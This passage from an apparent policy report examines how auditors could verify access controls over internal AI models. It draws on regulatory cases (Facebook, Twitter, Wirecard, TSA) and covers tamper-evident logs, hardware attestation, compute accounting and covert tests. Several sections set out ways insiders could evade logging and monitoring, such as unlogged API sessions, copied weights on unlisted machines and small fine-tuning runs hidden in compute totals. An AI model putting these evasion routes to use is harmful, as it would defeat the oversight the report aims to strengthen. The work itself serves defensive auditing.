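The FTC had noticed a possible gap, and Facebook added a control for acquisitions in 2015. But the FTC was asking Facebook to explain what its assessor had done. An AI company's regulator should be able to ask the assessor such questions directly and read the working papers.

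### Cambridge Analytica

In 2014 an app called "thisisyourdigitallife" collected information on millions of Facebook users, which Facebook's rules allowed until the company changed them later that year. The developer then broke Facebook's terms by selling the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Engadget's *FTC-mandated audit cleared Facebook's privacy policies in 2017* (2018) reports that Facebook discovered the sale in late 2015. According to CBS News, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has testified that executives knew by that December. The company did not tell the affected users at the time.

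The app collected the data during the period that PwC (2015) assessed, and Facebook discovered the sale during the next assessment period. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that PwC passed Facebook both times. PwC (2017) concluded that from February 2015 to February 2017, Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance.

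Nobody has established publicly whether Facebook told PwC about the sale, and the redacted report is consistent with either possibility. If Facebook didn't, PwC was missing the most important incident of the period; otherwise, PwC presumably decided that the incident did not undermine its conclusion.

Facebook's criteria may explain why PwC's assessment missed the misuse of user data better than any concealment does. PwC's 2013 report included Facebook's description of how it detected misuse by outside apps, which gave as examples complaints from users and apps without a working link to a privacy policy. An app with a working link could sell its data without triggering either check. Collecting the data broke no rule at the time, so the controls could have worked as designed while the data left Facebook. PwC's opinion might therefore have been correct by Facebook's criteria and still badly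 misleading to anyone who took it to mean that their data was safe.

Gray cites an interview in which Sandy Parakilas, a former Facebook employee, said he tried in 2011 and 2012 to persuade senior executives to use the company's contractual right to audit outside developers. This is his own account, but it suggests that interviewing the staff who dealt with developers could have been more useful than checking the written policy again.

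Facebook also gave some companies special access. MLex describes a June 2018 *New York Times* report that certain device makers could retrieve information about users' friends for a decade, even friends who thought they had blocked sharing with third parties. Facebook said the order's exception for "service providers" allowed this access. If the report is right, these companies had something close to a standing exemption from users' privacy settings, whether or not the order allowed it.

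PwC reversed its opinion in a June 2019 report, submitted more than a year after the scandal became public and the FTC reopened its investigation. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC could not complete its assessment of the two years to February 2019, but said it would have concluded that the controls were not effective. It found that Facebook's control for privacy incidents, including misuse by third parties, was not appropriately designed. The controls may have deteriorated since 2017, but it seems more likely that PwC had learned which problems to look for.

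In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle the FTC's claim that it had violated the 2012 order. The violation remains an allegation, but the sale of the data and PwC's clean opinions are established.

### Twitter's live systems

The FTC's 2011 order against Twitter dealt directly with staff access. In its original complaint, the FTC alleged that Twitter had given almost all of its employees administrative control of the service for about three years, and that intruders had gained that control twice in early 2009. The order required a security programme and an outside assessment every other year for ten years.

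Peiter Zatko, a well-known security researcher, was Twitter's head of security from late 2020 until the company dismissed him in January 2022. That July, he sent a disclosure to the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department, alleging that about half the staff, several thousand people, had access to Twitter's live systems. During the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, he wanted to lock those systems in case an employee tried to sabotage them. According to the disclosure, he learned that this was impossible because every engineer had access and no log recorded who went in or what they did.

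Twitter responded that it had dismissed Zatko for poor performance and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. It told reporters that engineering and product staff could access live systems only with a business justification. The two accounts are partly compatible, since thousands of engineers might all have had a justification that Twitter accepted. An assessor who checked only that a justification was recorded could have passed a control that excluded almost no one.

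Zatko's claims about access remain allegations. If they are accurate, a decade of outside assessments did not lead Twitter to fix a weakness much like the one in the FTC's first complaint. He told a Senate committee in September 2022 that the FTC was in effect letting companies grade their own homework. The FTC had brought a new case against Twitter that May, which ended in a $150 million penalty and a stricter order, but that case concerned the use of people's phone numbers and email addresses for advertising.

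After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, a dispute arose about whether the assessor was independent of the regulator. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had taken on the assessment under the new order but then withdrew. In July 2023 the company, by then called X, asked a federal court to end or modify the order. X cited testimony from an Ernst & Young partner and alleged that FTC staff had pressed the firm to reach negative findings. The government denied this, and a judge rejected X's request that November. A regulator could reduce this risk by agreeing on the tests in writing before the work begins and keeping a record of everything it tells the assessor afterwards.

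The FTC's investigation also found an attempt to override access controls. In a February 2024 letter to Congress, FTC chair Lina Khan wrote that Musk had told staff in December 2022 to give an outside writer full access to Twitter's systems. Long-serving security employees instead operated the systems themselves on the outsiders' behalf. By this account, users' data was protected because a few employees were willing not to follow the order literally.

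### What the FTC changed

Facebook's 2019 settlement replaced the old order with a much stricter one, which took effect in April 2020. Facebook then hired a different assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti.

| | PwC under the 2012 order | Protiviti under the 2019 order |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Examined management's assertion by inquiry, observation and inspection | Must gather facts, sample and test independently, without relying primarily on management's word |
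| Information from Facebook | Unclear whether PwC heard about the Cambridge Analytica sale | Facebook must provide all relevant information and incident reports, and must not mislead the assessor |
| Choice of assessor | Facebook engaged PwC | Facebook proposes a firm; the FTC and a committee of Facebook's board can approve or remove it |
| Who receives the findings | Facebook's management, and the FTC (only on request after the first report) | The FTC, the Justice Department and the board committee, which meets the assessor without managers present |
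| What the public sees | A heavily redacted report | A heavily redacted report |

The FTC (2019) said the rule on evidence would help the assessor identify gaps, and its fact sheet said the assessor must "look under the hood". But JD Supra notes that the company still selects the assessor. Gray had suggested that the FTC hire and direct the assessor while the company pays. That would give the assessor less reason to please Facebook, though X's complaint suggests that companies would then accuse the assessor of pleasing the regulator.

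The FTC made similar changes in its data-security orders against other companies. Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote in January 2020 that assessors would have to identify the evidence for their conclusions and keep their documents available to the FTC. The agency would also decide every two years whether to reapprove the assessor.

### Whether the changes worked

Protiviti's first assessment of Facebook covered the six months to April 2021. Protiviti stated that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. It based its evaluation on NIST principles (Swift, 2021, *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'*). It found the foundations of an effective programme in place, but also "gaps and weaknesses" that required substantial further work. For example, Facebook had not yet fully established independent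 oversight of its product teams.

PwC's first assessment had also covered about six months of a new programme, and PwC gave a clean opinion while listing areas for improvement. The contrast suggests that the new rules made the assessor more critical, but this is only one comparison. The later assessor was also a different firm, working after a scandal and a $5 billion penalty, under an order that specifically required it to report gaps. Facebook (2021) told the FTC that it was already addressing the findings.

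In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order again. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya (2023) said the proposal rested partly on the assessor's finding that Facebook had not complied with its privacy programme's requirements. The proposal would have stopped the company, by then called Meta, from releasing new products until the assessor was satisfied with the programme, according to Fortune (2023). American Action Forum, a think tank, objected that the FTC was relying on an early report from 2021 when a newer one was due soon. Meta (2024) replied that it had already dealt with the findings and that the findings affirmed its programme.

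By January 2025 the FTC had got no further than deciding on its own authority to modify the order (FTC, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of*, 2025). So the assessor had given the regulator evidence it could act on, but the FTC and Facebook had spent well over a year arguing about it. An AI company's leaders could do a great deal with a model in that time. These events also don't show whether users' data became safer, though EPIC and other campaign groups argued in a coalition letter that the reforms had been ineffective.

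Outsiders can't settle the argument from the published documents. The law firm note in WSGR Data Advisor (2023) says redactions in the FTC's proposal make it unclear which gaps the assessor found. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* reports that the public version of the assessment omits even the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and the number of people it interviewed. Swift attributes the redactions largely to a 2019 Supreme Court decision that gave companies more say over what counts as confidential. Hiding a weakness that attackers could exploit may be reasonable, but knowing the number of interviews would probably not help them.

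## Evidence from third parties that do not depend on the company

PwC gathered its evidence about Facebook's privacy controls from inside the company. Financial auditors also use a company's own staff and records, but for some figures they can get external confirmation, which is evidence they obtain directly from a party outside the company. If a company claims to have €10 million in the bank, the auditor writes to the bank.

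### How a confirmation works

The PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets the rules for confirmation in audits of US public companies, for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as generally more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. The auditor selects the items to confirm, sends the requests and receives the answers. If a bank replies to the company by mistake, the auditor has to ask the bank to resend the reply directly to the auditor.

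The auditor can ask the bank whether it agrees that the balance is €10 million, or can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. A blank form may produce better evidence because the bank has to look up the figure, though fewer recipients reply. Asking for a reply only if the recipient disagrees produces the weakest evidence, because the auditor learns little from silence.

The auditor also has to find a respondent who knows the answer and consider any sign that the respondent has a reason to mislead. A reply from an unexpected address is a warning sign. The auditor may send requests through an electronic intermediary, but not if the company could override the intermediary's controls. For cash, the auditor can check the bank's own records, for instance on its secure website, instead of sending a letter.

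FTX's auditors broke the spirit of these rules when they accepted Bankman-Fried's own signature as confirmation of Alameda's debt. According to the Federal Register (2023), the PCAOB replaced its older standard partly because its inspectors kept finding problems with other auditors' confirmations, and it had disciplined auditors who lost control of the process.

### Parmalat and Wirecard

Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, collapsed in December 2003. The SEC's *Parmalat Finanziaria S.p.A* summarises the regulator's civil complaint, which alleges that Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary, claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and securities at Bank of America. The account did not exist. Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton, had relied on a forged confirmation. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, reports that Parmalat had told the auditors to send their confirmation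 request to an address belonging to one of its own lawyers.

Two of the auditors may not have wanted a true answer. *Financial Scandals and the Role of Private Enforcement* (Ferrarini and Giudici, 2005) describes allegations that they knew about the frauds and proposed creating Bonlat to hide them from the next audit firm. Rules about how confirmation requests are mailed don't protect against an auditor who is complicit.

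In December 2003 the Italian market regulator, Consob, asked Grant Thornton to check the account. According to Accountancy Age's *Auditor caught up in Parmalat black hole*, Bank of America replied that it had "no current account relationship" with Bonlat and that the confirmation, dated 6 March 2003, was false. Parmalat's administrator later sued the bank, alleging that it had helped the group disguise loans as equity investments. Even if that allegation was true, the bank answered truthfully about the account.

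Wirecard, a German payments company, became insolvent in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. It had claimed that a trustee held the money in escrow accounts at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, and from 2019 at two banks in the Philippines. Its auditor, EY, did not check with OCBC directly between 2016 and 2018, according to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*. EY relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. OCBC later said that neither the trustee nor Wirecard had ever had an escrow account there.

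The trustee was outside Wirecard but hardly independent of it. The Irish Times (2023) reports that in March 2016 he made a statement that nearly exposed the fraud. Wirecard's managers rushed to find an explanation, and the trustee then told EY that he did hold the cash. EY has cited Singapore's bank secrecy laws, though a customer can normally allow its bank to answer an auditor.

Rödl & Partner's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse des Ermittlungsauftrags* (2021), written for the German parliament, found that EY had demonstrably studied Wirecard's dealings with its Asian partners in depth. But in the 2018 audit, EY appears to have checked the revenue from those dealings only indirectly, through confirmations from the partners and the trustee, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in ‘dynamite’ report*. EY's auditors seem to have understood Wirecard's business far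 better than FTX's auditors understood FTX's, but this didn't help because they sought confirmation from the wrong people.

Asking a bank for confirmation can also fail if a bank employee is dishonest. The Next Web reports that one of the two Philippine banks suspended an assistant manager who had apparently signed a false document, and the other moved to dismiss an officer who had allegedly fabricated a certificate. Philstar (2020) reports that the fraud ended when the two banks told EY they could not match the account numbers to any account.

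Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on listed audit clients in the country for two years. According to The Irish Times (2024), the judge in the trial of Wirecard's former chief executive said in court that EY could have exposed the matter more than a year earlier.

A true reply from the real bank was decisive in both cases. But by then Parmalat had failed to repay a bond, and KPMG had failed to verify Wirecard's cash in a special investigation. Confirmation is strong evidence when an auditor insists on it, but auditors may not insist until the company is in trouble.

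### Does an AI session have a counterparty?

One argument for doubting that auditors could verify access to AI models runs as follows:

- Every bank balance has a counterparty, the bank, which keeps its own record of the same balance.
- An employee's session with an internal model has no counterparty, because the employee, the model and the log all belong to the same company.
- An auditor who wants to know what sessions took place therefore depends on the company's logs.

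The claim about banks is sound for money that a company says it has, because the bank owes that money and has its own reasons to keep the record accurate. The claim is weaker for anything the company leaves out, since an auditor can't write to a bank that nobody has mentioned. AS 2310 partly deals with this by suggesting that auditors also ask known banks about loans and guarantees. An auditor looking for an executive's unlogged sessions always has this harder problem of finding what the company has omitted.

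The claim that sessions have no counterparty is too strong. AI companies buy many services from outsiders, whose systems record part of what happens. Contracts differ, but these outsiders would typically see the following:

| Outside party | What it sees | What it cannot see | Dependence on the AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host, which rents out machines | Which machines the company rented and for how long; amounts of data moved; changes to cloud permissions | Who used a model that the company runs itself, and for what | Often high: the company may be a huge customer, and the host may own part of it |
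| Identity provider, which checks sign-ins | Which account signed in to which application, when, and from which device | Anything after the sign-in; routes that skip the sign-in | Usually low: one customer among thousands |
| Data-centre operator | Power use, cooling, and who entered the building | Which programs ran | High if the company rents most of the site |
| Chip maker | How many chips it sold and where it sent them | What anybody does with them | High for the largest buyers |
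| Electricity supplier | The load of the whole site over time | Any single job or user | Varies: a data centre may be its largest local customer |
| Log custodian, which stores copies of entries | Every entry that the company sends, and when it arrived | Every session that produced no entry | High if the company chooses and pays it |

The identity provider could be the most useful of these third parties at the invented company, because the executive may still have to sign in despite the standing exemption. An auditor could send the provider a blank-form request: "List every account that signed in to this application between January and March." If the provider listed 41 accounts and the company had cleared only 40, the auditor would have found the executive's account without reading any code. Asking the provider to confirm that "the 40 cleared researchers signed in" would not have revealed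 the extra account.

The request would fail if the executive used a direct network connection or an API key, since neither involves signing in. Kahn reports that the founder of a company that runs an electronic confirmation network for banks knows of several cases in which dishonest executives deliberately chose obscure banks outside the network. The founder has a service to sell, but an executive at an AI company would have the same reason to choose a route that no outsider records.

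Cloud hosts are of limited use as a source of evidence. A host has to count requests when a customer pays per request for a model the host runs, but when an AI company rents whole machines for research, the host charges the same whether or not anyone uses them. The host also may not be impartial. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which runs its own data centres, so much of its work may have no outside host.

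Commercial dependence alone doesn't disqualify a respondent, as Bank of America's reply about Parmalat suggests. A host's billing software records machine hours automatically, before anybody knows what an auditor will ask, so somebody at the host would have to alter records to give a false answer. A log custodian deserves more suspicion because it learns about sessions only from the company. If the company controlled what the custodian received, the custodian's confirmation would be about as reliable as the Wirecard trustee's.

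No outsider routinely keeps a complete record of sessions for its own purposes, so the auditor can confirm only parts of the log from outside records.

### Logs that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to its entries. The usual tool is a hash, a short code that a program computes from data. The digital fingerprint of a model's weights is one example. In a hash chain, the program computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash.

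Suppose the invented company uses a toy rule: start with 1, and for each session multiply the previous code by 31, add the number of the account that opened the session, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. After the first session, by account 12, the code is 1 × 31 + 12 = 43. After the next, by account 27, it is the remainder of 43 × 31 + 27 = 1,360, which is 363. Suppose somebody later edits the log so that account 27 appears as account 19:

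| Session | Account | Code in the original log | Code after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 27 (edited to 19) | 363 | 355 |
| 3 | 8 | 294 | 46 |
| 4 | 33 | 174 | 462 |

The edit changes every later code. If the auditor already has the final code, 174, the edited log no longer matches it. The auditor would also detect the deletion of session 3, because the chain would then end in 319. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which has about 10^77 possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries that produce the same one.

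An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute every code and present 462 as the original. The company therefore has to regularly send the final code outside the company, such as to a regulator or a public website. If it does this every midnight, an administrator can still rewrite today's entries, but not yesterday's.

A Merkle tree does the same job more conveniently for large logs. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one code, the root, remains. The company publishes only the root. In a log of 10,000 sessions, the company can prove that one session was included by showing that entry and 14 codes, without revealing the other entries.

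Suppose the executive, whose account number is 41, opened a session between sessions 2 and 3. Because of the exemption, the software wrote no entry. The chain still runs 43, 363, 294, 174, and the published code still matches. Hashing protects only the entries in the log, so stronger cryptography doesn't solve this completeness problem.

Website security offers a partial solution. Several web browsers reject a website's certificate, the file that establishes the site's identity, unless it comes with proof that public logs have accepted it. Anyone can still create an unlogged certificate, but it will be of little use. An AI company could set up its machines to reject any request that lacks a receipt from an outside log. Nobody could then hold an unlogged session on those machines, provided that the machines actually run the software that enforces this rule.

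### Checking what a machine is running

Hardware attestation can provide evidence of that. It is a technical check with no accountant's opinion in it, despite the name. It typically works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a hash of the software that loads.
3. The auditor sends the machine a random number, so that the company can't reuse an old answer.
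4. The chip uses its key to sign the random number and the hash together.
5. The auditor verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of the code the auditor has reviewed.

A match is good evidence that the machine loaded the reviewed code. The manufacturer effectively serves as the outside party, and it did its part before the company received the machine.

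But someone still has to read the code. If the access software contains a line that exempts the executive, the chip will still sign the software's hash, and the hash will match. The exemption could also be a setting in a database that the hash doesn't cover, as it partly was at FTX.

A machine that the auditor doesn't know about is a bigger problem. If somebody copies the weights of the helpful-only model to another machine that runs ordinary software, every machine on the auditor's list will still pass. Researchers with physical access have also defeated hardware protections of this kind, and some of an AI company's staff have that access.

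### Counting the computing power

Every session uses computing power, even if no log records it, so an auditor can look for unlogged sessions through compute accounting. The auditor adds up the chip-hours the company owned or rented, then subtracts the hours spent on training jobs, tests, logged sessions and idle time. The company needs to explain any hours left over. Outsiders such as the cloud host can confirm part of the total, which makes it harder for the company to hide whole machines.

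Suppose the invented company rents 10,000 chips for a 90-day quarter, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and the auditor can account for them to within 1%. Anything under 216,000 chip-hours could then disappear into the error. If each session occupies eight chips for 15 minutes, it uses two chip-hours:

| Hidden activity | Chip-hours | Share of the quarter's total |
|---|---|---|
| The executive's 300 unlogged sessions | 600 | 0.003% |
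| Fine-tuning a model on 8 chips for a day | 192 | 0.001% |
| Running many copies of a model on 2,000 chips for a week | 336,000 | 1.6% |
| A training run on 1,000 chips for 20 days | 480,000 | 2.2% |

The accounting would have to be 360 times more precise to detect the executive's sessions. It is much better at detecting a leader who secretly runs thousands of copies of a model, which may be the more dangerous use. But it would not detect a small fine-tuning job, which could alter a model's behaviour.

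The auditor could look only at the machines that run the helpful-only model. Suppose there are 16 chips, which provide 34,560 chip-hours in the quarter. The 10,000 logged sessions use 20,000 of these, and the executive's sessions use another 600, or 3% more. The auditor could still miss the difference, because sessions vary in length and a chip can often serve several at once. If the auditor overestimated the chip-hours used by an average session by 3%, the logged sessions would appear to account for all the use.

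The cloud host's bills can't settle the matter, because they charge for all 34,560 chip-hours regardless of use. Nor can the electricity supplier's meter, which covers the whole building. Only the machines' own counters are precise enough, and these belong to the company. The auditor would want copies of their readings sent automatically to someone outside the company, through software checked by hardware attestation. Even then, the auditor would catch only sessions on the machines it had chosen to watch.

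### What is ready in 2026

The methods differ widely in maturity. Hash chains and Merkle trees are decades old, and sending one short code a day to a regulator takes almost no resources. Hardware attestation is available on common server processors and some AI chips, but checking one machine is much easier than covering every machine and route in a large research cluster. AI companies already track computing power to schedule jobs and pay bills, but auditors have no accepted standard for reconciling those records with session logs.

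Many companies may also lack a complete log to protect. Anthropic's plan for central logs of all its critical AI development was still unfinished in August 2026.

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the two highest AI Assurance Levels (AALs), including the one that calls for tamper-evident logs and hardware checks, were "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund the missing research, and the leading companies to try out AAL-3 and later AAL-4 with auditors.

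The organisational difficulty may be harder than the technical one. If a research team changes its software several times a week, the hash changes each time, and somebody has to review the new code. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. A strict version of that rule could make an opinion on a research cluster expire within days, while a looser version would leave time for somebody to add an exemption.

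An auditor could ask an identity provider for confirmation in 2026 without any of this technology. The company would only have to give the provider written permission to answer. The auditor should view the sign-in records in the provider's own system or receive them directly from the provider, because accepting a screenshot from the company would repeat EY's mistake.

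## Unannounced and covert tests of access controls

An identity provider can tell an auditor who signed in to a model, but not whether anyone at the company would have stopped a person who was breaking the rules. To find that out, the auditor can arrange for somebody to break a rule harmlessly, with permission, and watch what happens. Four kinds of test are easy to confuse:

| Test | What the company knows beforehand | What it can reveal at the invented company | What it can miss |
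|---|---|---|---|
| Announced test | What the auditor will test, and when | Whether the access software refuses an uncleared account | Anything that staff fix for the day |
| Unannounced inspection | That an auditor may come, but not when | Whether today's permissions and log settings match the policy | Misuse that left no trace by the time the auditor arrived |
| Covert test | A few people know; those who operate the control don't | Whether reviewers notice an improper request and act on it | Kinds of misuse that nobody thought to imitate |
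| Penetration test | Varies | Whether a skilled attacker can get past the technical defences | How often staff catch ordinary rule-breaking |

A document review can establish that reviewers are supposed to question suspicious sessions under the policy, but not whether they do so when the session belongs to their boss.

A penetration test may also be covert, but it succeeds if the tester finds one way in. The covert tests discussed here repeat similar violations enough times to estimate what share the company catches.

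Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, consider unannounced spot checks at AI companies, like those inspectors already use for nuclear material, drug factories and British food businesses. They expect companies to resist, because a company may need time to vet the evaluators, prepare devices for them and find staff to answer questions. A company could do most of this once, at the start of a contract, and then be ready for a visit on any day.

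The amount of notice an inspector can safely give depends on how quickly somebody could hide the evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In countries that have accepted its Additional Protocol, it can ask for access to some locations at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already on the site. That is too little time to dismantle an enrichment plant, but an engineer could delete a standing exemption from access controls in a minute. An auditor of an AI company would need either to give almost no notice or to have a history of changes that the company can't rewrite.

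Brundage and colleagues reserve unannounced inspections for AAL-4, but a spot check needs no new technology, so an auditor working at AAL-2 could include one now.

### Covert tests at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), screens passengers at US airports. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), covertly tests the TSA. In 2015, undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 95% of trials, according to *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015).

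The Christian Science Monitor's *Changes at TSA following Homeland Security airport probe* reports that the precise figure, 67 of 70 attempts, came from anonymous officials and that the secretary of homeland security would not discuss the classified results. Officials later confirmed the results to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*, but the government has not published them.

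Inspector General Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, told a Senate subcommittee that his staff had tested eight airports, whereas the press reported dozens. He also said that the testers were auditors without special knowledge or training, not the expert "red teams" in the press reports. If he was describing the same tests, their lack of training makes the result worse, because a real attacker could prepare.

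If the leaked figure is right, screeners caught 3 of 70, or about 4%. Allowing for chance, the true catch rate was probably between 1% and 12%. So even a small test can show that a control is failing badly.

Roth's auditors tested the checkpoint as a whole and found "layers of security simply missing". The department's secretary ordered a plan of action within 24 hours of hearing the preliminary results, and the TSA's acting head lost the post. Two years later the failure rate was around 80%, according to an anonymous source cited in International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test*. This may be an improvement, though the two rounds of tests may not have been equally hard.

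The same office has also tested who can get into the secure areas of airports, which is closer to controlling access to AI models. According to Roth, tests published in 2012 found vulnerabilities that could let uncleared people reach aircraft and checked baggage without an escort. DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of Access Controls to Airport Secure Areas* (2019) again found vulnerabilities.

The TSA's experience with covert tests of its own screeners suggests that an AI company that tests its own access controls may get overly favourable results. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how a contractor repeated the tests that local airport staff had been running. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, and the TSA concluded that its earlier results had probably been too favourable, partly because local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret.

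The TSA then had headquarters teams repeat some of the local tests. GAO compared the two sets of results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the following six months. The results agreed closely enough to meet the TSA's standard for checked baggage, but not for passenger checkpoints. An AI company's tests of its own access controls therefore deserve limited trust unless outsiders repeat some of them.

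GAO also found that the TSA had hardly tested the lanes where trusted travellers get lighter screening. The TSA's risk assessment described 20 ways of attacking through those lanes, but only one of the 30 test scenarios that local and headquarters teams used in 2017 involved the lanes. In the same way, executives at an AI company could easily end up with lighter controls than everyone else and almost no tests of those controls.

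Finding a weakness didn't ensure that anybody fixed it. The TSA's Inspection office, which runs its own covert tests, submitted nine vulnerabilities to a process for resolving them, but by September 2018 the agency had formally resolved none.

### Nuclear plants and banks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tests the guards at nuclear power plants with mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, at least once every three years. Plants learn the date in advance because a surprise attack on armed guards could get somebody killed, and because the plant needs a second shift of guards to protect it from real attackers during the exercise. But notice also gives a plant time to prepare, and in 2003 GAO reported that plants had used extra guards or barriers during these exercises.

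In 2007, GAO investigators covertly tested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission by applying for a licence to buy radioactive material for a company that did not exist, and the commission issued it. They also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when it wanted to visit the premises. Both regulators presumably had sensible rules on paper, but the test showed which of them would check an applicant's claims. An auditor could similarly test whether an AI company's clearance process checks what applicants say.

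The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, which began in 2014, and the European Union's TIBER-EU framework, from 2018, come closest to what an AI company would need. In both, specialist firms imitate real attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. A small control group inside the tested firm knows about the test and can stop it, but the staff who defend the systems don't know about it. Afterwards, the testers and defenders review the attack together. These schemes show that covert tests on critical live systems are manageable. But the control group usually includes or answers to senior managers, so the schemes are poorly suited to testing them.

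### A covert test at the invented company

Suppose an outside auditor runs a test over one quarter. A committee of outside directors authorises it in writing. The control group consists of the committee's chair, a lawyer, the lead auditor and one engineer who can halt the test. The head of security is not told, because the security team is among those being tested.

The auditor arranges 30 requests that break the company's rules but can do no harm. In some, an employee without clearance asks to use the helpful-only model. In others, a cleared researcher gives a purpose that the policy forbids, or a senior person asks an administrator to leave a session out of the log. Staff volunteers make the requests, and each knows only about their own. Every request leads to a decoy, which appears in the model inventory as a helpful-only model but returns only fixed, harmless text.

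The auditor spreads the requests over random dates and avoids testing the same reviewer twice with the same kind of request. According to GAO, the TSA similarly excludes results from officers who have already seen the test item. The TSA sets such rules before testing begins so that nobody can later drop inconvenient results.

The auditor also has to define success beforehand. Here, a request counts as caught if the software or a person refuses it, or if a reviewer flags it within 48 hours. The company counts as having responded if it caught the request and someone with authority investigated within five working days and closed off any access that had been granted. Catching and responding need separate scores, because an alert doesn't protect anything if nobody follows it up.

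The test ends after the quarter, or earlier if it stops being secret. The engineer stops it immediately if a request might reach a real model, if a real incident begins, or if the company is about to discipline a volunteer or call the police.

### What 27 out of 30 means

If the company catches 27 of the 30 seeded requests, its measured catch rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 98%. There would be only about a 2.5% chance of catching 27 or more if the true rate were 73%, and about the same chance of catching 27 or fewer if it were 98%.

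A company that advertised "90% detection" from this test would therefore be claiming too much. If it caught 108 of 120 over a full year, the interval would narrow to between 83% and 95%, provided the controls stayed the same. Even catching 30 out of 30 would show only that the true rate was above about 90%, with 95% confidence.

Suppose the company followed up only 24 of the 27 tests it caught. Its response rate across all 30 tests is then 80%, with an interval from 61% to 92%. For a model that could help someone plan a cyberattack, the response rate is more important than the detection rate.

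Sampling the log estimates how often staff break the rules, and seeding estimates what share of those violations the company would notice. Suppose reviewers also found nine real violations that quarter. If they catch 90% of violations, there were probably about ten, and they missed one. If their catch rate is at the bottom of the interval, they missed about three. Both estimates assume that real violations are as easy to catch as seeded ones, which is doubtful when the violator is an insider who knows how the monitoring works.

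An average can also hide whose violations the controls miss. Suppose 27 of the requests came from junior staff and three from executives who had agreed to help, and the company missed only the executives' three. The overall catch rate would still be 90%. If the controls treated everyone alike, the chance of all three misses falling on the executives would be 1 in 4,060. This result is strong evidence that the controls treat executives differently, but it gives only a rough estimate of the executives' catch rate, because catching none of three requests is consistent with a true rate of anything up to about 71%. An auditor concerned about leaders' access should seed many more requests at their level and report those results separately.

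### Objections to testing in secret

One objection is that a test might damage the systems it is meant to protect. Charnock and colleagues warn that live testing can trigger false alerts or disrupt real work, and suggest labelling the evaluators' traffic so that the company can filter out the alerts. In a covert test, only the control group should see the label, or reviewers would know which requests to ignore. Testing a decoy removes most of the danger but misses faults that affect only the real model. The auditor can look for those in an announced test.

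The testers could also face legal trouble, since using a computer system without permission can be a crime. Charnock and colleagues recommend a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to take legal action over good-faith work within an agreed scope. That promise binds only the company, so if a test touches a cloud host's machines, the auditor needs the host's permission as well.

Staff may reasonably resent being tricked. By law, a TSA screener who fails a covert test must retrain before doing that job again. An AI company would do better to tell all staff that covert tests take place, and to report failures by control, not by name. If an administrator obeys an executive's improper order, that is mainly evidence about the company. Staff might also start dismissing real violations as tests, so they should treat every alert as real until the control group tells them otherwise.

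A leaked schedule would make the results look better than they should. Testers from the TSA's Inspection office notify an airport's security director only just before they start, test several checkpoints at once, and leave after the first round because word spreads. A leak is difficult to detect from the results of only 30 requests. If all three misses came in the first half of the test, the staff might have found out about it, but the same pattern would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

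### When the people who would authorise the test are its subjects

A company can satisfy all of these conditions and still test only junior staff. An executive who approves a test of executives knows when to follow the rules. Authority for such a test therefore has to come from someone other than the executives being tested, and there are three plausible sources.

A committee of outside directors can give permission for a covert test on the company's behalf without telling the chief executive. This doesn't work if the chief executive can dismiss the committee, as a founder with most of the votes can. A regulator doesn't depend on the founder, but it would need a law giving it the power to run such tests, and it would have to learn the company's systems well enough to avoid breaking them.

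The third source is a contract, signed before the audit year begins, in which the chief executive agrees that the auditor may run a set number of tests on dates the auditor chooses. The tests cover every account, including the chief executive's own. Executives may sign more readily when they have no particular session to hide. They can still cancel, so the contract should require the auditor to tell the attestation's readers and any regulator if the company withdraws. This seems the most practical choice for 2026, because it doesn't require a new law or an unusually brave board.

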